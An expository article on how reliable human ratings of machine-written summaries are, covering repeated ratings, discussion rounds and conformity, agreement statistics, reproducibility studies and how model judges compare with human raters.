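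This method identified the best systems more reliably than dividing ratings equally among systems in simulations based on translation data. Another version also accounts for how close the scores are, so it doesn't waste ratings on a leader that is already far ahead. Since some systems are then rated on fewer items, the researchers estimate how difficult each item is and adjust the averages. The method suits a team that wants to pick a winner, but it is a poor choice if the team also wants precise scores for the weaker systems.

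### When repeated ratings are worth the cost

Repeated ratings are worth paying for when the label on each summary matters. A hospital deciding whether a particular summary is safe to use can't rely on rating errors averaging out over hundreds of others. Repeated ratings are also worth paying for when setting gold ratings, because one wrong label can fail a careful trainee again and again.

For yes/no questions, a team can get a majority of three without paying for three ratings of every item. If the first two raters agree, a third can't change the result, so the team needs a third only when they differ. With the 72% agreement between raters that Stiennon and colleagues report, this would take an average of 2.28 ratings per item, 24% fewer than three. The team should calculate agreement from the first two ratings only, because third raters see only disputed items.

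Measuring agreement also requires repeated ratings, but only for some summaries. In the earlier example with 300 ratings, a team could rate 240 summaries once and another 20 three times. The variance of the system's average score would rise only from 0.0033 to 0.0037, compared with 0.0067 if every summary got three ratings. Twenty summaries give only a rough estimate of agreement, particularly if few of them are bad, but they could reveal a serious misunderstanding early enough to correct it.

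When the goal is to rank systems, money is usually better spent on more articles and more raters, with each rater judging every system's summary of a given article.

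## Does discussing disagreements improve the ratings or only the agreement?

Voting and averaging leave each rater's score unchanged. A team can instead ask raters who disagree to look at the summary again, often together. Agreement nearly always rises afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the ratings improved, because the raters may have merely deferred to one another rather than corrected their mistakes.

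### Rechecking scores in SummEval

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 now-obsolete models generated from 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization, and the third a thesis.

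In the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. In a second round, an expert had to recheck any score that was more than two points from another expert's if the other two experts were within one point of each other. If scores differed by more than two points but no single expert stood out in this way, all three rechecked theirs. They could see one another's first-round scores and discuss contested cases. Alpha rose to 0.71, though the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

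The crowd workers had no second round, and their average scores barely correlated with the experts'. Random error can't explain this. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the workers' alpha of 0.49 implies a reliability of about 0.83 for the average of five workers, and the experts' first-round alpha implies about 0.68 for the average of three experts. If both groups had been measuring the same thing, their averages could have correlated at up to about 0.75 (the square root of 0.83 × 0.68).

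Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores. One summary repeated itself ("camera camera camera") but got its facts right. The experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. This is a reason to trust the experts more than the workers, but it doesn't show whether the experts' second round of ratings was better than their first.

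### Why the second figure is partly built in

Alpha for numerical scores usually counts squared differences, so a few large gaps can account for most of the disagreement. Suppose two raters score 100 summaries, with these (invented) results:

| Gap between the scores | Summaries | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |

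The observed disagreement, Do, is 164 / 100, or 1.64. If the disagreement expected by chance, De, is 2.8, alpha is 0.41. The eight summaries with a gap of more than two points contribute more than half of the total. If the raters narrow those eight gaps to one point and leave their ratings of the other 42 summaries unchanged, Do falls to 0.86 and alpha rises to 0.69 (assuming De stays the same).

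Alpha also rises by the same amount whichever raters change their scores to agree with the others. Suppose Ann notices the invented sale in the Marlow Bay summary and gives it a 1 for consistency, while Ben gives it a 4 and Cara a 5. Under the rule in *SummEval*, only Ann has to recheck, because the other two are within a point of each other. If she moves to 4, the scores become 4, 4 and 5. If Ben and Cara had instead found the error and moved to 1 and 2, the scores would be 1, 1 and 2, with the same gaps.

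Asking the rater who disagrees with the others to recheck makes sense when most mistakes are careless slips by a single rater. Like a majority vote, it works badly for errors that most raters miss. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing other people's scores could pull ratings towards the first-round average. They encouraged the experts to remain critical, but we can't tell from the final alpha whether they did.

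The clearest case of a built-in rise in agreement comes from a benchmark of product summaries, which combine customer reviews with descriptions and technical specifications. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025), three raters scored summaries of 50 products by 14 models on seven dimensions, giving 14,700 ratings. In the second round, the raters discussed every gap of two or more points until it was one point or less. The last column of the table shows how much of the disagreement this removed, measured as the fall in 1 − alpha.

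| Dimension | First alpha | Second alpha | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.91 | 57% |
| Coverage of product aspects | 0.77 | 0.89 | 52% |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Relevance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Match with reviewers' sentiment | 0.66 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Specificity | 0.61 | 0.84 | 59% |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.86 | 53% |

Alpha was bound to go up because the procedure couldn't end while any large gap between scores remained, though Attri and colleagues say that the rise validates their evaluation framework. When three scores all lie within a point of each other, the average squared difference between pairs is at most 0.67. If the scores as a whole have a standard deviation of one point, the expected disagreement, De, is 2, and alpha can't be lower than 0.67 even if the raters don't fully agree on any summary.

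The second round removed about the same share of disagreement over faithfulness, which raters can check against the product data, as over specificity, which is partly a matter of taste. This doesn't suggest that discussion worked mainly by exposing factual mistakes. A rule that closes every large gap, whatever its cause, would be expected to produce the same pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the raters were conforming, and agreement was already good in the first round, with an alpha of 0.70.

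An earlier benchmark of opinion summaries, *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), also used three raters, two rounds and the same seven dimensions. Average alpha rose from 0.50 in the first round to 0.80 in the second. The earlier raters were probably less consistent than those in the later benchmark, whose independent first-round ratings reached 0.70. Comparing that 0.70 with the earlier benchmark's final 0.80 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

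### Testing raters on new summaries

Whether raters agree more on new summaries is a better test of discussion, and of training, because they can't repeat an agreed score from memory.

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, included a test of this kind. Two medical students in their fifth year rated plain-language summaries of medical trials, written by three models that are now obsolete. On a four-point scale, they judged how accurately each summary described the patients, the treatment, the alternative it was compared with, and the outcomes that the trial measured. After a training phase, they proceeded as follows:

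1. Both students rated 30 summaries. They often disagreed, so the researchers made the instructions clearer and more detailed.
2. The students independently rated the same summaries again, along with 30 more. Agreement improved, but they still disagreed substantially about patients and outcomes.
3. They discussed the worst disagreements from the second 30 and reached a consensus on how to rate them.
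4. They independently revised their earlier ratings, then independently rated 15 new summaries, which they did not discuss.

Joseph and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would choose every answer equally often. They reported agreement for all 75 summaries and for the 15 new ones, so we can estimate it for the other 60.

| What the summary describes | All 75 | Earlier 60 (estimate) | 15 new summaries |
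|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Alternative | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Outcomes | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the discussion was effective. All four figures moved in the right direction, and direct copying can't explain the higher agreement on the new ratings. But with only 15 summaries, agreeing on one more or one fewer changes kappa by about 0.09 to 0.10. The improvement for outcomes is smaller than that, the improvement for patients is equivalent to agreeing on about one more summary, and only the improvement for treatment is equivalent to more than two.

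There was also no control group. By the time the students rated the new summaries, they had already rated 60 others and received better instructions, and the new summaries may have been easier. Any of these differences could have raised agreement without the discussion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had two people label 120 records of AI agents at work, then label them all again independently before meeting to settle their remaining disagreements. Raw agreement on one question rose from 65.0% to 74.2% between the two rounds of labelling. If agreement had been measured only at the start and after the meeting, this improvement would have been attributed to the meeting.

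A controlled study could randomly assign pairs of raters either to discuss their disagreements or to spend the same time rating more summaries alone. Both groups would then rate the same new set of summaries. Any difference in agreement between the groups could be attributed to discussion, and comparing each group's ratings with gold ratings would show whether discussion also improved accuracy.

*Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021) provides another test on new summaries, though the paper doesn't present it as one. Two master's students in linguistics served as the experts. They first rated 50 summaries of discussions in a German telecom company's customer forum, scoring nine aspects of quality on a five-point scale. Crowd workers had made the summaries by copying sentences from the forum posts. The experts then held "mediation meetings",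 in which they explained their ratings wherever they disagreed and aligned their scores if they reached a consensus.

Later, the same two experts rated 27 summaries by TextRank, an old program that also works by selecting sentences, and held meetings about those. Averaging the published figures over the nine aspects gives these results:

| Summaries | Raw agreement before | Raw agreement after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
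|---|---|---|---|---|
| By crowd workers, rated first | 44% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| By TextRank, rated later | 35% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |

Average kappa was 0.63 by the end of the first set of meetings, but it fell back to 0.15 when the experts independently rated new summaries. Whatever they had agreed on in the meetings seems not to have carried over.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Iskender and colleagues think TextRank's unnatural summaries were harder to rate. Without the first meetings, agreement on these summaries might have been even lower. The experts also used the same task design both times, and the researchers left adding the criteria from the meetings to future work. The students in *FACTPICO*, by contrast, had clearer written instructions and stayed with the same kind of summary.

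Iskender and colleagues caution that such meetings inherently make ratings converge, and that the effort raters put into the meetings clearly influences the scores. They still consider the meetings necessary for reliable expert ratings. The higher kappa mainly shows that two people who tried to reach a consensus often did. It is weak evidence that meetings produce more carefully considered scores, although they may well do so.

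### Conformity and plain oversights

Stiennon and colleagues reported that researchers' agreement with one another rose from 73% to 95% after discussion. In response, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) argue in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* that agreement after discussion may reflect a desire to conform. They point out that psychological research suggests the judgments groups settle on aren't necessarily better than the ones their members started with.

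In the best-known experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif (1936), people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. When people heard one another's estimates, their own gradually converged. Their agreement couldn't have been a sign of accuracy, because the light was stationary.

Raters of summaries, by contrast, can often check the source to see who is right. If Ann points out the invented sale and Ben and Cara then lower their scores, they are responding to evidence they had overlooked. This fits the results in *Cicero*, where crowd workers became more accurate when they argued about questions with known answers.

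How much disagreement is of this kind? *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) gives a count from a different task. Two people judged whether a note written to correct or add context to one social media post also applied to another post. They agreed on 74.2% of 186 pairs and then discussed the 48 on which they differed. The researchers sorted the causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases | Share |
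|---|---|---|
| Reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a keyword | 13 | 27.1% |
| Whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed an opinion | 14 | 29.2% |
| Ambiguity, or differences in interpretation and background knowledge | 21 | 43.8% |

The raters resolved all 48 disagreements through discussion. For the 13 oversights, the final label is probably more accurate than at least one of the original labels. For the other 35, the raters may have found a better reading or just settled on a convention. A convention can be useful if the team writes it down, but it doesn't mean the earlier answer was wrong.

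Another limitation is that raters usually discuss only the summaries they disagree on. If Ann had also missed the invented sale, all three raters would have given the summary a high score and nobody would have looked at it again. Adding a few summaries with unanimous scores to each discussion would give raters a chance to catch shared mistakes. It would also make it less obvious that they are expected to bring their scores closer together.

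### Choosing which disagreements to discuss

Raters may score a summary differently because they are unsure about it or because each is sure of a different answer. Discussion is better suited to the second case, because unsure raters may just need more information.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a way to separate ambiguity from disagreement, in which each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement is the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap. The actual overlap is the share of one rater's range that falls within another's, and the overlap expected by chance is the width of that other range on a scale from 0 to 1.

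Suppose two raters judge how well the source supports "Victorian", and how acceptable it is to leave out the £2.1 million repair bill:

| Question | First rater | Second rater | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for "Victorian" | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| Leaving out the repair bill | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raters' wide, overlapping ranges for "Victorian" suggest that they are unsure, and telling them when Queen Victoria reigned might help. On the repair bill, they hold firm, conflicting views. Chen and Zhang propose a procedure in which people discuss cases like this to write a guideline for later raters, not to agree on a score.

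Chen and Zhang tested the idea on two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, with 50 items each. Forty crowd workers discussed items in small groups and suggested guidelines, such as one saying that criticism of policies rather than people isn't toxic. For each task, the researchers then recruited three new groups of 25 workers and gave one group the original instructions, one extra context and one the new guidelines. None of these workers had taken part in the discussions, so conformity among those who had couldn't directly affect the results.

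The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity among the tenth of items with the most disagreement. Across all items, they had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang suggest that some guidelines were too narrow or too vague to help with other items. For example, one guideline was to rate words linked by cause and effect as more similar, but raters could still disagree about whether a pair was linked that way.

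The most disputed tenth is only five items per task. The researchers chose these items because the first group had disagreed about them, so disagreement would tend to fall when the items were rated again, even without discussion. The group with extra context is a partial check on this, because it rated the same items and showed no significant fall in disagreement. The results are modest evidence for discussing a few strongly disputed items and writing down the outcome. They don't show that the ratings became more accurate, because neither task had gold ratings in this experiment.

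### Reporting agreement from before the discussion

Agreement measures such as alpha assume that raters work independently. In peer review at the journal *PLOS ONE*, reviewers could see one another's decisions after the first round, so *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) measured disagreement separately in each round.

The difference matters when another team uses a published figure to plan its own study. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a team would need about six independent ratings per summary to reach a reliability of 0.80 based on the experts' first-round figure in *SummEval*, but only two based on the second-round figure. A team that relied on the second figure without repeating the rechecking would collect far too few ratings.

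Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, report agreement properly. Three raters judged claims from machine-written summaries of financial reports on a five-point scale. They assessed whether the report supported the numbers, whether it supported the analysis, and whether the summary linked each number to the right explanation. The researchers calculated agreement from the independent ratings, before any discussion:

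| Question | Claims | All three identical | All within one point | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Link between them | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The raters discussed the most extreme conflicts, in which one had given a 1 and another a 5, only afterwards. The researchers used the resulting consensus scores to test an automatic measure but did not change the agreement figures.

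The two middle columns suggest how much a different procedure could have changed those figures. The raters were at least two points apart on 24% of the claims about numbers. Attri and colleagues' rule would have required the raters to discuss each of these claims until the gap closed. The share within one point would then have been 100% by definition, and alpha would probably have been much higher.

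A paper that has only post-discussion ratings can at least say so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, had raters discuss conflicting labels before finalizing them, and it states that the published agreement doesn't measure independent reliability. Raters could keep their own label if the discussion hadn't convinced them, which reduces the pressure to conform and leaves the remaining disagreements in the data.

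## Does higher agreement mean that the ratings are right?

Even when raters work independently, their agreement doesn't show that their answer is correct. Ratings are reliable if other raters, or the same rater on another day, would give the same ones, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure.

Suppose three raters are asked to choose the more faithful of two summaries of the Marlow Bay story. One reads, "Marlow Bay council voted to close the Hartley Road pool in September." The other is four sentences long and includes the invented sale. All three raters skim the story and choose the longer summary because it seems more thorough. If they do this with every article, agreement will be nearly perfect, and neither extra ratings nor discussion will reveal the mistake. The RoSE workers' ratings also rose with length, although longer summaries contained more of the reference's facts.

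A preference that raters share can make a better protocol produce lower agreement. Suppose length and quality are unrelated, and 20% of the variation in each rater's scores comes from quality, 50% from a liking for long summaries that every rater shares, and 30% from random error. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.70, because the liking for length counts as agreement, but each rater's scores correlate with true quality at only 0.45, the square root of 0.20. If the team removes the effect of length, for example by comparing only summaries of equal length, quality accounts for 40% of the remaining variation (0.20 / 0.50). The correlation between raters falls to 0.40, while each rater's correlation with true quality rises to 0.63.

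| | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One rater who rewards length | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Average of ten raters who reward length | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| One rater who ignores length | 0.40 | 0.63 |

One rater without the preference is more accurate than ten with it, though far less reliable. Reliability still matters, because the ratings' correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.40 caps that correlation at 0.63, but a reliability of 0.96 doesn't guarantee a high one. The crowd workers in *SummEval* and in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed fairly well with one another, yet their scores barely correlated with the experts'.

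### What inconsistent raters cost

A rater who gives identical summaries different scores must be wrong at least once. In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) looked for such cases in the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly evaluation of summarization systems. Teams could enter two versions of a system, and these sometimes produced the same summary, which gave 230 to 430 identical pairs a year. One rater judged all the summaries on a topic in random order, usually with others between the two copies.

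The table shows how consistently each of the seven raters in 2011 scored about 60 such pairs. It also shows how closely the ranking of systems, after the researchers dropped the topics of the least consistent raters, matched the original ranking (Spearman's rank correlation). Responsiveness is how well a summary meets the request for information.

| | Alpha of each rater with themselves | Ranking without the worst rater | Ranking without the two worst |
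|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.52 to 0.87 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Responsiveness | 0.49 to 0.93 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| Pyramid score | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.978 | 0.960 |

The rankings barely moved, mainly because each system's score is an average over dozens of topics. The correlations are high partly because the new rankings reuse most of the original ratings. They show that one or two erratic raters didn't determine the outcome, but the rankings could still be wrong, because a preference shared by all seven raters would still affect the rankings after any two were removed.

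The evidence on single summaries is less direct. Owczarzak and colleagues compared each rater's scores with ROUGE-2, an automatic measure of how many two-word sequences a summary shares with reference summaries. ROUGE-2 is a crude measure of quality, but it always gives identical summaries the same score, so a rater's random errors lower the correlation. When they excluded the least consistent rater, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.63 for readability and from 0.77 to 0.83 for Pyramid scores, but it didn't change for responsiveness. With seven raters, these averages imply that the excluded raters' correlations were about 0.30 for readability and 0.43 for Pyramid scores. So a single summary's score can depend heavily on who rated it, even when the ranking of systems does not.

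A rater can give two copies of a summary the same Pyramid score but credit them with different facts, so Owczarzak and colleagues also had software search each summary for wording that the rater had accepted as a fact in other summaries on the topic. One of the raters who judged readability most consistently was poor at picking out the same facts each time.

### Should a team discard disputed ratings?

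If inconsistent ratings are mostly noise, dropping them should help. Owczarzak and colleagues tried this with the training data for CLASSY, a program that predicts human scores. They call the results encouraging, but only 12 of the 20 correlations they report went up, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the idea on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. They made four training sets, each with 2,000 comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a mix of agreement levels like that in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons.

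The model trained on the least agreed comparisons was clearly the worst at predicting people's choices, and the one trained on the mix was the best. The researchers also compared the models' scores with the expert ratings in *SummEval*. These are the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) for the most accurate version of each model:

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
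|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mix of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The mix beat the most agreed comparisons on coherence and relevance but did much worse on consistency with the source. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that different levels of agreement teach a model about different aspects of quality. That may be true, but they also say that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mix, and it scored 0.69 on consistency while the mix scored 0.35. Since two such similar sets differed this much, the smaller gaps between the mix and the most agreed comparisons are weak evidence. The randomly chosen test comparisons may also have favoured the two training sets that resembled them. The evidence that the least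 agreed set did poorly is much stronger.

When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the mix again gave the best results and the set with the lowest agreement gave the worst. They scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries, which is another crude measure.

Comparisons that split raters evenly and comparisons on which they all agree are probably both less than ideal for training a model. In one comparison, 22 people split 11 to 11 between two reasonable summaries of a post about where to go on a road trip. A label for this pair is effectively random, and 2,000 labels like it would teach a model very little. In another, all 22 rejected a summary with a sentence that made little sense. A model that sees only such easy pairs can learn to avoid nonsense but not to choose between two decent summaries. Comparisons that split 60 to 40 are noisy, but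 a model can still learn from many of them what people slightly prefer. Gooding and Mansoor suggest letting software generate and label the easy pairs so people can spend their time on the hard ones.

Discarding disputed items also distorts an evaluation. Suppose raters compare two systems on 100 articles and agree on 60 of them. The first system wins 45 of those 60, and the votes split evenly on the other 40. Its win rate is 75% if the team drops the disputed articles, but 65% if the team counts each of them as half a win. The higher figure covers only the articles where the difference was easy to see.

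### Reporting the disagreement that remains

A team can instead treat disagreement as information about the summary. If careful raters split over "Victorian", the instructions leave its meaning open, and a single label would hide this. Gooding and Mansoor cite researchers who trained programs to predict the whole spread of answers (Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) or each rater's answer separately (Davani and colleagues, 2022). Fornaciari's team got better results even for labelling parts of speech, a much less subjective task than rating summaries.

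*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) proposes reporting results as a range. Suppose that 70 of 100 summaries are clearly faithful, 15 are clearly unfaithful, and 15 could defensibly go either way. The team would report a range from 70% faithful, which counts all the ambiguous summaries as unfaithful, to 85%, which counts them all as faithful.

A rule such as "when in doubt, mark it unfaithful" would remove the disagreement and produce a single figure of 70%. The opposite rule would produce equally high agreement and a figure of 85%. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear cases into a category in this way can raise agreement while lowering validity.

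The range accounts only for ambiguity that at least one rater noticed. If every rater misses the invented sale, the Marlow Bay summary counts as clearly faithful, and the true share may be below 70%.

### Repeating an evaluation with other raters

High agreement within one group of raters doesn't guarantee that another group would reach the same conclusion. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeated published human evaluations of language technology to test whether their conclusions held.

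*Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization* (Ito, Fang and colleagues, 2023) repeated a study by Lin and colleagues (2022) of summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations. For each of two summarizers, PGN and BERT, Lin's team had compared a standard version with one that related what the customer said to what the agent said. As in the original, three native Mandarin speakers scored every sentence for informativeness, lack of repetition and fluency. All three rated the summaries of the same 10 conversations and divided those of another 90 among themselves.

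Raters agreed equally well in both studies (average kappa 0.48), and the 32 published averages correlated at about 0.90 with those from the repeat. But the repeat didn't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the new versions were generally better. For BERT, the new version's overall score was no better than the standard version's for either speaker, and it was significantly worse for summaries of the customer's side (0.66 against 0.70).

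A correlation of 0.90 is compatible with this because the original averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, while the two versions of a summarizer never differed by more than 0.04. Small shifts that hardly affect the correlation can reverse a difference of that size. With scores for the shared conversations averaged, each study found four significant differences between versions, but only one was the same in both. Ito and colleagues point out that Lin's team ran many significance tests without correcting for the number, and drew conclusions from differences that weren't significant. The repeat didn't reverse any difference that was significant in the original, so the studies don't flatly contradict each other, but the original claim was stronger than its ratings could support.

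Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, bring together the repeats from 2023 to 2025. They measure how far the scores from the original and the repeats spread around their mean, using a coefficient called CV*. They consider values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. These are the results for summaries:

| What raters judged | Raters in each study | Rating format | CV* |
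|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual summaries, informativeness | 7 | Best and worst of four | 1.1 |
| Customer-service conversations, three dimensions | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2.8 to 9.9 |
| Long documents, overall quality | 4 | Better of two | 33.9 |
| Meetings, informativeness | 4 | 1 to 5 | 55.5 |

The top figure comes from one repeat and the others from two, so they aren't strictly comparable. Lin's study does well on this measure even though its main conclusion didn't hold up, so similar scores don't guarantee the same conclusion. For the long documents, the system that won in the original study also won in one repeat but narrowly lost in the other.

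Ratings of factual accuracy aren't necessarily more repeatable. In one study, two raters looked for errors in definitions of scientific terms written by three computer systems, and could look things up online. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. When the study was repeated, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems had almost disappeared.

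Across 26 sets of evaluations, results tended to be easier to reproduce with more raters and fewer possible answers. Comparisons were somewhat more reproducible than direct ratings, with an average CV* of 16.4 against 23.1, and the two least reproducible results came from asking raters to count things. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the studies differed in many other ways and several of the 26 sets come from the same original papers. Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last, and no ReproHum results from 2026 seem to have appeared.

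Some errors come from how an experiment is run rather than from the raters. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz report that, while preparing to repeat earlier experiments, they found flaws in every one they had selected. These included loading the wrong system's output, dropping participants without a fixed rule, and reporting the wrong numbers. Raters could agree perfectly about a summary from the wrong system, and neither kappa nor alpha would reveal the mistake.

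### Model judges that disagree with themselves

Mei and colleagues note that researchers increasingly collect human ratings to test model judges (language models that score texts), but fewer than half of the papers in their review gave an agreement figure. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that an evaluation should support the same conclusions when repeated, particularly if researchers use it to test other measures. If a second group of raters would rank the summaries differently, a judge that passed when tested against the first group's ratings might fail against the second group's.

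Model judges can be inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three older open-weight models the same prompts three times. On SummaC, a collection of summaries labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source, the alpha for each model's agreement with itself ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the researchers also tested the models with this randomness switched off, which makes a model give the same answer every time. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, measured against human labels.

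| Model judge | Alpha with itself | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off randomness makes model judges worse, but the drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Perfect consistency brought no gain in accuracy, as the model now makes the same mistakes each time. A majority vote across runs helped a little, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of them.

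The researchers note that the benchmarks they used don't include data on whether human raters would repeat their own answers. In the study by Owczarzak and colleagues, raters' agreement with themselves on readability and responsiveness ranged from an alpha of 0.49 to 0.93, so people aren't obviously more consistent than these models, though the tasks were different.

How good a model judge looks also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. On consistency in *SummEval*, the best alpha between a model judge and the experts was 0.73, close to the experts' 0.80 among themselves. The crowd workers agreed with neither the experts nor the models. A team with only the crowd ratings would therefore have rejected a judge that a team with the expert ratings might have accepted.

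### When models and people disagree about the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues compared model judges with people on 14 yes/no classification tasks from political science, such as whether a text is about taxes. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts for each task, following the same written instructions. The researchers skipped training and discussion because these would have given them information that the models didn't have.

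In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and their alphas with every model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, which were harder, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and their alphas with the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of tasks, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

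The models also had trouble with the same texts as the researchers. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, but only 66% when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with one another about texts that the researchers had disagreed about.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous texts and instructions. To test this, they rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and everyone labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers had written the new rules and may have remembered the texts, but neither explains why most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

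They conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake, which seems right. They also say that quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive people to capable models, which is harder to justify for summaries. The tasks didn't require anyone to check a summary against a source, and a trained team would probably have agreed more, which might have exposed a gap between people and models. Models and people may also struggle with a text because it is hard rather than ambiguous. For example, if only one sentence in a 40-page report contradicts a detail in the summary, raters and models would both be divided over that detail even though it is false.

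### What a noisy human standard can show

Suppose human labels for faithfulness are right 85% of the time. If the raters and a model judge make mistakes independently, the judge matches the labels with probability:

h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

Here h is the probability that a human label is right, and j is the probability that the judge is right. The second term covers cases where both are wrong, which also count as matches because there are only two possible answers.

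| Model judge | Judge is right | Judge matches the labels |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the raters, with independent mistakes | 85% | 74.5% |
| More accurate, with independent mistakes | 95% | 81.5% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters | 85% | 100% |

This test scores a judge by its agreement with the raters, so a perfect judge scores 85% and one that copies all the raters' mistakes scores 100%. If the raters and the judge both favor longer summaries, that shared preference raises the judge's score.

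Two raters with independent mistakes would also match each other 74.5% of the time. A judge that does equally well looks like another rater, which is the pattern Nakamura and colleagues found. But without the assumption of independent mistakes, a judge that matches 74.5% of the labels could be right from about 60% to 90% of the time. It is at the low end if the labels are right whenever the judge disagrees with them, and at the high end if the judge disagrees with every wrong label.

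A team can still use noisy labels to identify a judge that does little better than guessing. It can also use them to choose between two judges, provided neither shares more of the raters' mistakes than the other. In the table, a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 7-point difference in matches, so the team needs more summaries to detect it. But a judge that shares the raters' preference for longer summaries could still match more of their labels than a more accurate judge does.

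The same problem arises when researchers use models to settle disagreements between groups of raters. Belz and colleagues also had language models do the rating task for three evaluations that had produced contradictory results when repeated. For the long-document summaries, the models' results agreed with the original study's, but the two systems' average ranks were only 0.02 apart (1.33 and 1.35). Such agreement makes the original result more believable only if the models and the original raters are unlikely to share a bias.

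To find a shared bias, a team needs some summaries whose correct ratings don't depend on the raters' opinions. For example, it could take a faithful summary of the Marlow Bay story and make a longer copy that includes the invented sale. If the raters and the model judge both score the longer copy higher for faithfulness, they agree on a wrong rating.
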